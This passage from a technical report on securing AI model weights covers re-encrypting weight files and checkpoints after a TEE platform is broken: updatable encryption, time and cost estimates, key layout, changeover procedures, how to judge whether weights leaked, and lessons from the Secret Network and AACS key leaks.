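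4. The server encrypts the existing file again under D₂, without removing the first layer, and deletes the old version.
5. To read the file, the owner opens the header and removes the D₂ layer, then the D₁ layer.

The server never has access to D₁, so it can't decrypt the file. A thief who has only D₁ can't remove the outer layer. The full scheme hides the number of updates by filling unused space with random-looking padding, so the owner has to set a maximum number of updates at the start.

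Other schemes avoid the layers by using a function F with a special algebraic property:

F(k₁, i) + F(k₂, i) = F(k₁ + k₂, i)

The owner encrypts block *i* of the file, mᵢ, as mᵢ + F(k, i). To move it to the key k′, the owner sends the server the difference k′ − k. The server adds F(k′ − k, i) to the block, which gives mᵢ + F(k′, i) because F(k, i) + F(k′ − k, i) = F(k′, i). Everspaugh and colleagues used this method in ReCrypt, an elliptic-curve scheme that passes their stricter test. Boneh and colleagues built a faster version from lattice problems. In their version the equation holds only approximately, so each block needs spare bits to absorb the errors.

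Boneh and colleagues measured all three schemes on one processor core. The speeds are for 100 KB messages, and the size increases are for 32 KB messages.

| Scheme | Encryption | Re-encryption | Increase in file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, up to 128 updates | 3,030 MB/s | 3,766 MB/s | 19% |
| Lattice-based | 65 MB/s | 80 MB/s | 36% |
| ReCrypt | 0.12 MB/s | 0.14 MB/s | 3% |

The layered scheme comes close to the processor's top speed for ordinary AES, which was 4,450 MB/s. ReCrypt is far too slow for weights, since one core would need almost three months to re-encrypt a terabyte. Everspaugh and colleagues recommend it for small, valuable data such as payment card details.

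The layered scheme would enlarge a weight file by much less than 19%. It adds 32 bytes to each message, plus 48 bytes for each update it allows. If the owner treated each 4 MiB chunk as one message and allowed 20 updates, the file would grow by about 0.02%.

Its main drawback is that reading gets slower with each layer, and after about 50 updates it is slower than with the lattice-based scheme. Boneh and colleagues recommend the layered scheme for files that need 10 or 20 updates over their lifetime, which should be enough for most models. The six breaks compared earlier became public within 14 months. Even if each had required an update, 20 updates would have lasted more than three years at that rate.

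*PRGUE Schemes* (Andreeva and Weninger, 2025) presents another family of updatable encryption that avoids the slow algebra and, like the layered scheme, uses only symmetric cryptography.

### Whether updatable encryption is worth using for weights

An owner with a trusted machine has little reason to use updatable encryption, because the machine can decrypt the file and re-encrypt it at ordinary AES speed. The new file has a single layer of encryption, so existing software can load it and it doesn't get slower to read with each break. The machine could be the owner's own server or a TEE close to the storage, on hardware that the break doesn't affect. The TEE avoids moving terabytes over a slow connection.

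Updatable encryption is more useful when the owner has no trusted machine near the storage and the storage company must not see the weights. The owner then sends a short token instead of downloading the whole file and uploading it again. But the storage company still has to delete the old version, as Boneh and colleagues point out, and the owner can't check remotely that it has done so.

The token must also be kept from anyone who has the old data key. In the layered scheme, the token contains D₂, so a thief who has both D₁ and the token can remove both layers. In the algebraic schemes, the thief can add the difference in the token to the old key to get the new one.

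Updatable encryption therefore helps least when the party storing the file is also the one suspected of breaking the TEE. A customer who has read D₁ from a server on its own premises can keep the old file, or use the token to decrypt the new one. Updatable encryption is better suited to a cloud storage company that the owner trusts to follow instructions but does not trust with access to the weights.

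MacDonald and Herwig (2025) built Akeso, a cloud storage system of this kind, because existing rotation methods leave stored files exposed indefinitely to anyone with a stolen key. Akeso is designed to restore secrecy after a key leaks. It uses a TEE in the cloud to coordinate the updates, so an owner responding to a TEE break would first have to check that the attack doesn't also work on that TEE.

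## Estimating the time and cost of re-encrypting large checkpoints

Before re-encrypting a file, the owner needs to know how long it will take, because the exposed key stays in use until the work is done. Encryption accounts for only a small part of the cost. Sending the new files to other sites usually takes most of the time, and most of the money goes to sending them and storing the old and new copies side by side.

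### A formula for the elapsed time

A program can read one chunk while it re-encrypts the previous chunk and writes the one before that, so the slowest of the three steps sets the pace. For a file of S bytes:

T = max(S/r, S/x, S/w) + D + V

Here r is the reading speed, w is the writing speed, and x is the speed at which the processor decrypts and encrypts. D is the time to send the new file to every other site, and V is the time to verify it.

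If one core decrypts *d* bytes per second and encrypts *e*, each byte takes 1/d + 1/e seconds, so *n* cores reach:

x = n / (1/d + 1/e)

The formula assumes that the storage can read and write at full speed at the same time. If reading and writing compete for the same disks, the owner should allow for up to S/r + S/w.

### How fast processors and storage are

BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* gives speeds for Google's encryption library on several server processors. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the formula. A 100 Gbit/s network link carries 12.5 GB per second.

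| Processor and code | Encryption, GB/s | Decryption, GB/s | Both, GB/s per core | Cores to fill a 100 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Genoa, older code | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 6 |
| AMD Genoa, newer code | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.05 | 3 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids, newer code | 12.7 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Intel Emerald Rapids, newer code | 14.0 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 2 |

These tests used 16 KB messages. Chunks of several megabytes may run somewhat slower, because they don't fit in a core's fastest cache.

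Tests inside a database also suggest that encryption need not slow storage much. AMD's *Accelerating Applications with AOCL Cryptography* (2026) reports that encrypted sequential writes stayed within 2% of the speed of unencrypted ones on both AMD and Intel servers. AMD used a mode of AES without authentication tags, so the result slightly understates the slowdown from authenticated encryption. The choice of software mattered more, since writes were over 60% faster with AMD's library than with a setup based on OpenSSL.

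The best public figures for storage speed come from MLPerf Storage, a benchmark that simulates saving and reloading training checkpoints. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that the fastest system in the 2026 round, which used 30 Everpure data nodes, wrote at 877.5 GiB/s. Microsoft's Azure Managed Lustre, a rented file system, wrote at 642.2 GiB/s. The fastest object store, NVIDIA's AIStore, wrote at 133.3 GiB/s, or about 143 GB/s.

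Vendors chose and tuned these systems, but large training clusters do have fast storage. Lockwood (2025) analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs and found that even trillion-parameter models need only a few hundred GB/s. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that a supercomputer's Lustre file system sustained 400 to 600 GB/s. An owner who re-encrypts on a single server will therefore probably reach the limit of that server's network link before the limit of the storage.

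### How large the files are

Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is slightly more than half a byte per parameter, because developers store serving weights at low precision.

Training checkpoints are much larger than the weights alone because they also hold the optimizer's state. According to OpenSFS (2026), MLPerf Storage simulates checkpoints of 105 GB for 8 billion parameters, 912 GB for 70 billion, 5.29 TB for 405 billion and 18 TB for 1 trillion. The three smaller checkpoints take about 13 bytes per parameter, a rate that would give only 13 TB for 1 trillion parameters. StorageReview describes the largest model as having 1.25 trillion parameters, which would explain most of the difference. The cases below use 18 TB, so they may overstate the work for a model with exactly 1 trillion.

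Checkpoints can accumulate quickly. VAST Data's *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training* describes an 800-billion-parameter training run in which a new checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes. At that rate, an owner who kept every checkpoint would have 1,000 within 28 days. *Beyond Throughput Benchmarking Storage* (Zheng, 2025) allows 1 PB for 1,000 checkpoints, or 1 TB each, which suits a model of around 70 billion parameters. At 18 TB each, 1,000 checkpoints would fill 18 PB.

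### What a cloud store charges

The request and transfer prices below come from worked examples in AWS's *Amazon S3*. The storage and internet prices come from flagbase.dev's *Amazon S3 Pricing* (prices last checked in April 2026), and the archive price comes from a guide by Wring.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| 1,000 write requests | $0.005 |
| 1,000 read requests | $0.0004 |
| Transfer between two US regions | $0.02 per GB |
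| Transfer to the internet | $0.09 per GB for the first 10 TB a month, falling to $0.05 above 150 TB |
| Standard storage | $0.023 per GB a month for the first 50 TB, falling to $0.021 above 500 TB |
| Deep archive storage | $0.00099 per GB a month |

Moving files to another cloud provider costs more. Google charges $0.03 per GiB in North America and $0.08 per GiB in the Asia-Pacific region to fetch data from S3 over a private network, plus other network and request charges, according to Google Cloud's *Storage Transfer Service pricing*.

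### Three worked cases

The first case is a 1 TB serving model that the owner stores at five sites. The second is an 18 TB training checkpoint with a backup in another region, and the third is an archive of 1,000 such checkpoints, also with a backup.

In the first two cases, one Genoa server uses eight cores and a 100 Gbit/s link to storage, and each remote site has a 10 Gbit/s link. For the archive, 12 such servers use an object store that reads and writes at 143 GB/s, and the link between the two sites carries 100 Gbit/s. One verification pass checks the decrypted contents before sending, and a second checks the encrypted files on arrival.

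For the 1 TB model, the calculation is:

- Reading and writing: 1,000 GB ÷ 12.5 GB/s = 80 seconds each
- Decrypting and encrypting: 1,000 GB ÷ (8 × 5.05 GB/s) = 25 seconds
- Distribution: 1,000 GB ÷ 1.25 GB/s = 800 seconds, with all four transfers running at once
- Verification: 2 × 80 = 160 seconds
- Total: max(80, 25, 80) + 800 + 160 = 1,040 seconds, or about 17 minutes

| Time | 1 TB serving model | 18 TB checkpoint | 18 PB archive |
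|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing, in parallel | 80 seconds | 24 minutes | 35 hours |
| Decrypting and encrypting | 25 seconds | 7 minutes | 10 hours |
| Distribution | 13 minutes | 4 hours | 17 days |
| Verification | 3 minutes | 48 minutes | 70 hours |
| **Total** | **17 minutes** | **5.2 hours** | **21 days** |

Distribution takes more than three-quarters of the total time in every case. Encryption adds no time because it runs alongside the reading and writing, which take longer.

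The costs below assume 100 MB per request and $0.10 per core-hour. The last row covers a second copy at every site.

| Cost | 1 TB serving model | 18 TB checkpoint | 18 PB archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core time for the cipher | Less than $0.01 | $0.10 | $99 |
| Requests | $0.29 | $2.09 | $2,088 |
| Transfer between regions | $80 | $360 | $360,000 |
| Storing both versions for 30 days | $115 | $828 | $756,000 |

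Running the cipher is by far the smallest cost. Even if the owner paid for all 96 cores while they sat idle waiting for the archive's storage, the bill would rise only from $99 to about $335. Storage is the largest cost if the owner keeps both versions for a month, but transfer costs more if the overlap lasts less than about two weeks (three for the serving model).

The cipher can still be the slowest step when a file stays on one very fast storage system. In the MLPerf test of the largest model, Everpure's system read at 588 GiB/s, which would deliver the 18 TB checkpoint in about half a minute. Eight Genoa cores would need seven minutes to re-encrypt it. Matching the storage system's speed would require about 126 cores, spread across enough servers to carry the traffic. Software that uses only one core is slower than even an ordinary link, since it needs 198 seconds to re-encrypt a terabyte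 that the link delivers in 80.

The owner can avoid most of the delay for the archive by re-encrypting each site's copy where it is. Each site then needs a trusted machine, but only keys and hashes have to be sent between them. If the second site's storage is equally fast, the work takes about three days instead of 21, and the owner avoids the $360,000 transfer charge. Deleting each old checkpoint a day after its replacement passes the checks would also cut the cost of the overlap from $756,000 to about $25,000.

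The archive is much cheaper to keep in deep archive storage, at about $18,000 a month per site, but harder to re-encrypt. The owner has to pay AWS to restore the files and to store the restored copies at the standard rate. Keeping 18 PB of restored copies for a week costs about $88,000, before the retrieval charge. AWS also bills for at least 180 days of deep archive storage, so deleting a checkpoint sooner saves nothing.

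An owner should therefore first ask which old checkpoints anyone still needs. Deleted checkpoints don't need new keys, and S3 doesn't charge for deletion requests.

### How many files each data key should open

The amount of work after a break also depends on how the owner divided the files among data keys. Suppose an owner has ten versions of a 1 TB model, each split into 64 files (shards), and stores all ten versions at five sites. At one site, an attacker reads the memory of servers running the newest version.

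| Layout | Data keys | Weights to re-encrypt | Stored files to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for everything | 1 | 10 TB | 50 TB at five sites |
| One key per model version | 10 | 1 TB | 5 TB at five sites |
| One key per shard | 640 | Up to 1 TB | Up to 5 TB at five sites |
| One key per site | 5 | 10 TB | 10 TB at one site |
| One key per version at each site | 50 | 1 TB | 1 TB at one site |

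Giving each shard its own key helps less than the number of keys suggests, because a server that runs the whole model needs all 64 of that version's keys. If the owner splits the model across eight servers and gives each only the keys for its own shards, an attack on one server exposes an eighth of the model, though a hostile operator could attack all eight.

The table applies to an attacker who can only read memory. Separate keys limit the damage from forged reports only if each key's policy also lists the chips that may receive that key.

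For an archive, separate keys can save far more. If every checkpoint has its own key and the vulnerable training servers received only the keys for the latest 20, the owner has to re-encrypt 360 TB instead of 18 PB. The transfer charge falls from $360,000 to $7,200.

Using a single key for the whole archive would also come close to the limit for AES-GCM, the cipher. The US standards agency NIST allows at most 2³² encryptions (about 4.295 billion) per key when nonces are random. Encrypting the archive in 4 MiB chunks takes about 4.292 billion.

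The extra keys take almost no storage space. At 60 bytes each, 640 wrapped keys take 38 KB, and AWS sets no limit on the number of data keys under a master key. The number of key requests grows faster. Starting 200 servers takes 200 requests with one key per version and 12,800 with one key per shard, unless the key service can send keys in batches.

Separate keys for each site or customer cost more, because the same weights become a different encrypted file for each one. If the five sites could share one central store, a single set of ten versions would cost $230 a month, while five separately encrypted sets would cost $1,150. Storage systems that keep only one copy of identical data can't reduce this cost. Hugging Face's Xet, for example, splits files into unique chunks, according to the file page for HyperAccel's *tiny-random-kimi-k2*, but chunks encrypted under different keys no longer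 match.

Caches lose their benefit for the same reason. A cache near several customers can download one shared file and send it to all of them, but if each customer has a separate key, the cache has to download each customer's version.

The owner can avoid the permanent duplicates by encrypting a customer's file when the customer needs it and deleting the central copy after delivery. The encryption takes about 100 seconds per terabyte on one core if the owner starts from unencrypted weights on a trusted machine.

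Wrapping one data key separately for each customer also avoids duplicate files, but every customer's server unwraps the same key, so an attack on one customer exposes the file they all use.

One key per model version is a good compromise for servers that the owner or a trusted cloud provider runs. For servers on customers' premises, giving each customer a separate key for each version is usually worth the extra storage because it provides stronger separation.

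### Whether a cloud store can do the work without moving data

S3's rewrapping operation is tempting at this scale because AWS charges the same for it as for a write request. If each of the 1,000 archived checkpoints has 64 files, rewrapping them all costs $0.32 in request charges. One batch job can cover up to 20 billion files, according to AWS's *Update object encryption*.

But it doesn't replace any data key, so it can't take the place of re-encryption. It also leaves the file's checksum and last-modified date unchanged. An owner who encrypts weights before uploading them can compare checksums to test whether a file was re-encrypted, since re-encryption changes the checksum.

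Even for rewrapping keys, the operation can miss files. It fails on files under Object Lock, a setting that prevents changes for a fixed period, and doesn't support files that S3 encrypted with a customer-supplied key. An owner who runs it in bulk should check the batch job's completion report for failures.

### Changing over to the new files

The machine that re-encrypts the weights holds the old and new data keys and the readable weights, so it must not be vulnerable to the same attack. Otherwise an attacker could steal the new key before any server has used it. After the extraction of AMD's Milan seeds, for example, an owner could re-encrypt the weights on a Genoa or Intel server, provided no other known attack affects that server. The machine should also have swap files and crash dumps turned off, because either could leave readable weights on its disk.

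The owner should write the new file under a new name. If the program overwrites the old file chunk by chunk and then crashes, some chunks will need the old key and others the new one, and no server will be able to load the model. If the owner instead uploads the finished file under the old name, a server that restarts may try to decrypt the new file with the old key. Storage that keeps previous versions will also retain the old file, and the owner will keep paying for it.

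To check the contents, the machine computes a hash of the decrypted weights while it re-encrypts them. It then reads the new file back, decrypts it, hashes the result and compares the two hashes. Valid authentication tags aren't enough, because a bug could fill a chunk with zeros before encryption and the tag would still match.

The second read has to come from storage, since a cached copy could be correct even if the stored file is damaged. The MLPerf test, as NVIDIA (2026) describes it, clears the client's caches where necessary before reading checkpoints back, and an owner should do the same. The machine should also request the new key from the key service instead of using the copy in its memory. If the stored wrapped key is faulty, the owner will then find out while the old file still exists.

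Remote sites can check their copies without a key by comparing a hash of the encrypted file with one that the owner has signed.

Every record that identifies the old file also needs an update. NVIDIA says that rotating a model's key can change the file's digest (hash), the key ID or the release policy, and tells model providers to register the new details. If the virtual machine's image contains the old digest, the owner also has to register the new image's measurement.

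If the owner replaces the old digest before a site has received the new file, servers that restart there will reject the only copy they have. If the owner leaves the old digest in place indefinitely, an attacker with write access could put the old file back and servers would accept it. The owner should therefore let each site accept both files for a limited time.

During the overlap, the key service must release each key with the right file, and only to hardware the owner still accepts. NVIDIA recommends that, after a change to the key service, operators run attestation tests that should succeed and others that should fail. The same kinds of tests can check here that an approved server gets the new key and loads the model, and that an unapproved server gets neither the old key nor the new one.

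Servers already running on accepted hardware don't have to restart, because the weights they have in memory are the same in the old and new files. The owner can direct new starts to the new file and watch the log for requests for the old key. Once a site has started a server from the new file, the owner can disable the old key there. Waiting for every running server to restart would only give someone more time to steal a file that the exposed key opens.

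If a fault appears after that, the owner should make another new file from a trusted copy of the weights, because going back to the old file would put the exposed key back into use.

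## Deciding whether weights are still secret after their key reached a broken platform

Once servers load the re-encrypted file and the owner has deleted the old one, the exposed key no longer opens anything in the owner's storage, but someone may already have the weights. The owner has to judge how likely that is before deciding whether to keep paying to protect them and whether any safety measure can still depend on nobody else being able to run the model.

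### The argument that a released key can never be trusted again

Suppose the key service released the data key D₁ to a server in March, and in September researchers published a way to read that server's memory. On the strictest view, the owner should treat D₁ as stolen from March onwards, regardless of what they learn later.

Copying a key from memory leaves no trace, even in the key service's log. Copying the encrypted file also leaves no trace unless the owner logged every read of it.

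A flaw's publication date is a poor guide to when attacks could have begun, because the flaw was in the hardware before then. The processor flaw that later exposed Secret Network's master key became public on 9 August 2022, but its discoverers had told Intel about it on 5 December 2021, according to SGX.Fail. For those eight months, people outside Intel knew about the flaw while most users of the hardware had no reason to look for an attack. Others could have found it even before December 2021.

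Replacing D₁ in September does not protect a file that someone copied in March. *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly warns that anyone who obtains an encryption key may be able to read everything encrypted under it, past and future. An encrypted file gains no protection from predating the leak, though a signed message can. If someone received a signed message on day 1 and kept it safe, they may still have reason to trust it after the signing key leaks on day 15.

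NIST defines a key compromise as a failure of the mechanisms protecting a key, after which nobody can trust the key to provide the required security. The definition doesn't require proof of theft, so a data key inside a broken TEE arguably counts as compromised. NIST also calls an undetected compromise the worst kind.

The strict argument is convincing about the key. D₁ should never encrypt anything again, and replacing it is quick for a serving model, so borderline cases are hardly worth arguing over. NIST requires an owner to revoke a compromised key and stop encrypting with it, but allows controlled use of the key to decrypt existing data if whoever uses it knows the danger. That exception covers decrypting the old file once more to re-encrypt it with a new key.

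But the argument doesn't show that the weights have leaked. To get them, a thief would need either D₁ and the encrypted file, or a way to read the unencrypted weights out of a server. The owner can retire a key on suspicion alone, but needs evidence about particular machines and files to judge whether the weights are still secret.

### Ruling out physical access

If an attack requires someone to touch the server, the owner may be able to show that nobody did. *TEE Anchor* relies on this reasoning when it treats machines in a guarded data centre as safe from devices fitted between the processor and its memory. However, it does not cover attackers who reach these machines through poor management or tampering during delivery, and it makes the organisation running the machines responsible for preventing both.

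Inspecting the memory slots can reveal a device that is still there, but it can't rule out one that was removed earlier. The owner therefore needs records of the delivery route, the condition of tamper seals on arrival, every maintenance visit and everyone who entered the room.

The owner also has to match every entry in the key-release log to a chip at a known location, to rule out forged reports from machines elsewhere.

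A new attack can overturn a reasonable decision that the weights are still secret. After TEE.fail in October 2025, an owner might reasonably have decided that keys released to AMD servers at a large cloud provider were safe, because the attack required physical access. Skyfall and Mior, published in November 2026, need control of the host but no access to the memory modules. The owner then had to review the same releases again, even if every server had since been switched off. An owner should keep the release and custody records for as long as the weights matter, because the next attack may require checking something the last review didn't cover.

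### Knowing who controlled the machines

If an attack needs only control of the host, the owner has to consider everyone who had that control. If the owner's staff ran the servers, the evidence would include administrator logs stored on other machines, records of each change to the BIOS and hypervisor, and the results of a search for signs of an intruder. The search is necessary even if the owner trusts the staff, because an intruder using a hacked administrator account could have made an attack look like ordinary maintenance.

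Knowing who ran a machine may show that the operator had no motive to attack, but it can't show that the operator's systems were free of intruders. If a cloud provider ran the machine, the owner of the weights will usually have to rely on the provider's account of its own logs. If a hostile or uncooperative customer ran it, the owner may have no useful evidence.

The chance that a key leaked also grows with the number of servers that received it. Suppose 200 servers received the same data key, and the owner is 99.9% sure that each one didn't leak it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one server leaked the key is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Real risks aren't independent, since one intruder might reach the whole fleet, but the calculation shows why the owner can't establish that a key is still secret by investigating only a sample of the servers.

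### Showing that the attacker never had the file

A stolen key is harmless if the thief never gets a file that it opens. This can be the owner's best argument that the weights are still secret, because it holds even if an attacker stole D₁. To show this, the owner would need complete read logs for every copy of the old file since its creation, and proof that every copy is now gone. Copies include backups, caches, earlier versions kept by the storage system, and those on disks at other sites.

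The weights may still be secret if the attacker has the key but not the encrypted file. This condition usually fails on a customer's premises, because the customer already has the file. The same problem arises when one cloud company both runs the servers and stores the file. The condition is most credible when separate organisations handle storage and computing, and the suspected attacker had access only to the computing.

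An attacker may also be able to read the weights from memory while the model runs, without having the weight file. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through patterns in encrypted memory. The owner should check whether the published attack on the platform could have read enough memory to recover the weights. Network records may help because a terabyte of outgoing traffic is hard to miss, but they would not show a customer who controls the building carrying out a disk.

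| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody physically reached the servers | Delivery, maintenance and access records for each machine; a log matching every key release to a known chip | A gap in the records; an unexplained release; a later attack that needs no physical access |
| Only trustworthy people controlled the hosts | Administrator logs stored elsewhere; records of BIOS and hypervisor changes; a search for intruders | A stolen administrator account; a machine that nobody can identify |
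| The attacker never had the encrypted file | Complete read logs for every copy; confirmed deletion of all old copies | A forgotten backup; a copy on the attacker's premises; weights read directly from memory |

The owner doesn't need all three claims to hold. If the only known attack was physical, good evidence for the first is enough for now. If an attacker could have taken the key through the host, the owner needs either good evidence about who controlled every host or good evidence that no attacker could have obtained the file or read the weights directly.

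The customer with 40 servers ignored the owner's instructions during the shutdown. Because the customer controlled the hosts and had the file on site, the owner should assume that the customer could have a readable copy. The owner can therefore no longer call the weights secret from that customer, though this isn't an accusation. For the cloud provider's 160 servers, the owner could provisionally consider the weights secret if the attack is physical and the custody records are complete.

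### Keys that an attacker records now and opens later

An attacker can also obtain a data key long after the server that received it has stopped running. This can happen if the key service encrypted the data key to a long-lived TEE key and someone recorded the traffic.

1. In January, the key service encrypts D₁ to the TEE's public key and sends it. The attacker records the message but can't read it.
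2. In June, the owner shuts down the server, which nobody has attacked so far.
3. In September, the attacker uses a new flaw to extract the TEE's old private key from the chip or from saved data.
4. The attacker decrypts the January message and obtains D₁.

An owner who checked only whether the server was under attack while it held D₁ would miss this risk. It lasts until every copy of the TEE's private key is gone, and it covers every data key that the private key can decrypt. NIST calls this kind of private key a key-transport key and recommends using one for no more than two years in most applications. An attacker who extracts the key could therefore decrypt two years of recorded key releases.

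Secret Network shows that a one-time key on only one side doesn't solve the problem. Its users and its enclaves agree on message keys by a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two parties compute a shared secret from public values. Let G be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. The network has a long-lived private number *t* and publishes *t*G. For each message, the user picks a fresh private number *a* and sends *a*G. Both sides can then compute the same secret:

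*a*(*t*G) = *t*(*a*G)

Nobody can feasibly compute that secret from *a*G and *t*G alone. But anyone who later learns *t* can combine it with every recorded *a*G and decrypt all the old messages, even though each user chose a new *a*. A blockchain already records the encrypted messages publicly. SGX.Fail recovered this long-lived key and built a service that decrypts any transaction a visitor chooses from the network's test version.

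The remedy is for the TEE also to generate a fresh private number *e* for each key release. The virtual machine puts *e*G in its signed evidence, and the key service encrypts D₁ using the secret *ae*G. Both sides then erase *a*, *e* and the shared secret. The chip's long-lived key only signs the evidence, so an attacker who extracts it later can't use it to decrypt the recording. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic described earlier uses a temporary key pair this way. NIST limits such one-time keys to a single transaction and says to destroy a shared secret as soon as the parties have derived their keys from it.

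One-time exchange keys don't protect against the following:

- **An attack during the transfer.** Someone who can read the TEE's memory at that moment can take *e*, or simply D₁.
- **A forged report.** The attacker puts their own public key in the evidence, and the key service encrypts D₁ to them.
- **A saved copy.** If the virtual machine writes D₁ to disk encrypted under a long-lived chip key, as Secret Network's enclaves did with their master key, a copy of that disk is as useful to the attacker as recorded traffic.
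- **Repeated releases of the same key.** If 199 servers used one-time keys and one older server didn't, a recording of that server's key release could still expose D₁.
- **A future quantum computer.** NIST warns that large quantum computers will threaten ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchanges, including those with one-time keys. The draft revision that it opened for comment in NIST's *Comment on Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) adds quantum-resistant algorithms.

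The quantum threat matters less for weights than for state secrets if the weights lose most of their value before a quantum computer can break the key exchange. An owner who expects a model to stay dangerous for decades should use a quantum-resistant key exchange from the start, because upgrading later doesn't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded.

To check for delayed exposure after a break, the owner needs to know which protocol delivered each data key, whether the TEE used a new exchange key each time, and whether any server saved the data key. If any release used a long-lived key that the break could expose, the owner should treat every data key sent under it as possibly exposed, including those sent years earlier.

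### Erasing old copies by destroying their key

An owner who can't find every old copy of a file may hope to make them all unreadable by destroying the key D₁. This is called cryptographic erase, and it can take a fraction of a second regardless of the file's size. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) point out in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a draft for NIST, that it may be the only practical method for cloud storage, since the customer can't reach the physical disks.

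Cryptographic erase works only if no copy of the key survives. The draft advises considering it when the owner encrypted all the data before storing it, knows where the keys are and can erase every copy of them. If someone encrypted the key under a wrapping key, erasing the wrapping key can also work. The draft warns against relying on this method when backups or a third party (in escrow) hold copies of the keys, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where those copies were managed.

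The owner can't find a thief's copy of D₁, let alone erase it, so destroying the owner's copies after a TEE break gives no assurance about old files. If the owner hasn't yet re-encrypted the weights and checked the result, destroying those copies could also cost the owner access to the weights while the thief keeps it.

Cryptographic erase can also fail even if nobody has stolen the key. If a training system wrote a checkpoint unencrypted and encrypted it later, readable fragments may remain on the disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against using cryptographic erase in that situation, or when nobody knows whether it happened, unless someone sanitised the device before turning on encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups can expose the weights, however well the running model is protected.

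NIST published the final guidelines in September 2025. According to BitRaser, a data-erasure company, the guidelines keep the warnings about unencrypted data and outside copies of keys, and also call for detailed records of each erasure. For weights, the records should identify the file, every known copy of its data key, the wrapping keys and any error during deletion. Years later, these records may be the only evidence that a key had been deleted before researchers broke a platform.

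The best time to use cryptographic erase is before the platform is compromised. An owner retiring a model can check that no server or backup still has the data key, then destroy the key on a known date. If a new attack appears a year later, the old encrypted copies should remain unreadable unless the attack can recover the key from recorded traffic or saved data.

### Secret Network's disagreement over past data

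After Secret Network's 2022 leak, two groups reached different conclusions about secrecy from much the same facts. Anyone who extracted the network's master key, called the consensus seed, could decrypt every private transaction since the affected chain began. A freeze on new registrations didn't affect machines that already had the seed.

Secret Network (2022) reported that the vulnerability affected less than 5% of the nodes that had joined. About 20 affected nodes had joined since the flaw became public. Some belonged to the researchers, and the developers linked nearly all the others to known participants they considered harmless. The developers ejected vulnerable nodes, deleted those nodes' secrets, and said they were "confident that no data leakage has occurred".

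SGX.Fail said nobody could know for certain whether someone had already tried the attack on Secret Network. It noted that an ordinary operator with a vulnerable computer could have prepared the attack without meaning to, and might decide to finish it later. An attacker could also have used an existing safe node to prepare a copy of the seed for a vulnerable machine without recording a registration on the blockchain, so the developers' count of vulnerable nodes would have missed that machine. Secret Network considered such offline attacks theoretically possible but implausible.

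The developers' evidence makes widespread theft less likely. But they could explain only "nearly all" of about 20 machines, and one copy of the seed was enough to expose past transactions. It was therefore safer for users to assume, as the researchers advised, that the privacy of those transactions was no longer guaranteed. An owner of model weights would be in a similar position if they could explain all but one of the suspicious key releases.

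At the time, the network couldn't replace its seed. Its developers had begun work on seed rotation, which they said would limit any compromise to historical data. In 2025, after learning of the WireTap attack, Secret Network rotated the seed as a precaution, though it had no evidence that an outsider had stolen it. It also suspended new nodes and drew up a list of trusted ones. This was a better response than in 2022, but the rotation still protected only what users sent afterwards.

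### The AACS leak and discs already sold

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts films on Blu-ray and the discontinued HD DVD format, has the same limit. Each player contains secret keys, and manufacturers prepare each disc so that any player they haven't blocked can decrypt it. By April 2007, attackers had extracted enough keys from software players to decrypt every disc sold up to then, according to *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

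The AACS authority had the affected players updated with new keys, then blocked the old keys on new discs. According to CDRinfo, an AACS spokesman said that the information about disabled keys comes on new discs and devices. Discs already in people's homes didn't change, so the leaked keys still opened them.

The blocking was also slow. The first discs to reject the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after the first player key appeared online. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes part of the delay to a licensing agreement that gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice. On 17 May, before the official release, the software company SlySoft updated its copying program to open the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority blocked the others.

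SlySoft's patience shows why weight owners shouldn't assume a key is still secret just because nobody has revealed it. A thief may gain by keeping a stolen key hidden, and someone who only wants to run the model privately may never reveal it. Because SlySoft sold its program, the authority could expect to identify the compromised player by studying it, but a weight thief may release nothing that the owner could study.

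Each new AACS disc usually contained a different film, so new keys could protect new content. A model owner who re-encrypts the same weights lacks this advantage, because anyone who already copied the weights still has them.

### Weights that lose value with time

Weights can be worth protecting even if they won't stay secret forever, because they lose commercial value as better models appear. Most films similarly earn much of their money soon after release. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) models this decline for discs, and its result can help an owner decide how much secrecy is still worth paying for.

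Suppose a model's value at age *t* falls in proportion to e^(−t/L), where L is a time constant. After L months, about 37% of the value still lies ahead. If a thief publishes the weights at age T and destroys all their remaining value, the owner keeps this fraction of the total:

1 − e^(−T/L)

If the theft is equally likely at any moment and takes C months on average, averaging over T gives:

Fraction kept = C / (C + L)

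With L = 12 months and C, the average time before a successful theft, at 36 months, the owner keeps 75% of the value. If C is 6 months, the owner keeps a third. Six breaks were published within 14 months, but that doesn't mean C is about two months, because C counts only successful thefts. Good custody, separate keys and fast shutdowns all make C longer than the time between published attacks.

Princeton CITP guessed that attackers would break AACS players every few weeks while discs kept their value for months, so the studios would get little of the benefit. In its model, an attacker does best by waiting a while after the authority blocks one key before using the next, so that more discs come out in the meantime. SlySoft did something close to this four months later.

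For weights, the formula is only a rough guide to commercial loss. It assumes that the thief destroys all the remaining value at once, whereas a competitor might use the model quietly and take only part of that value. It also doesn't measure harm. A model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one goes on sale, though it may give attackers less of an advantage as defenders improve. An owner might therefore stop paying to protect an old commercial model while still treating the theft of a dangerous one as serious.

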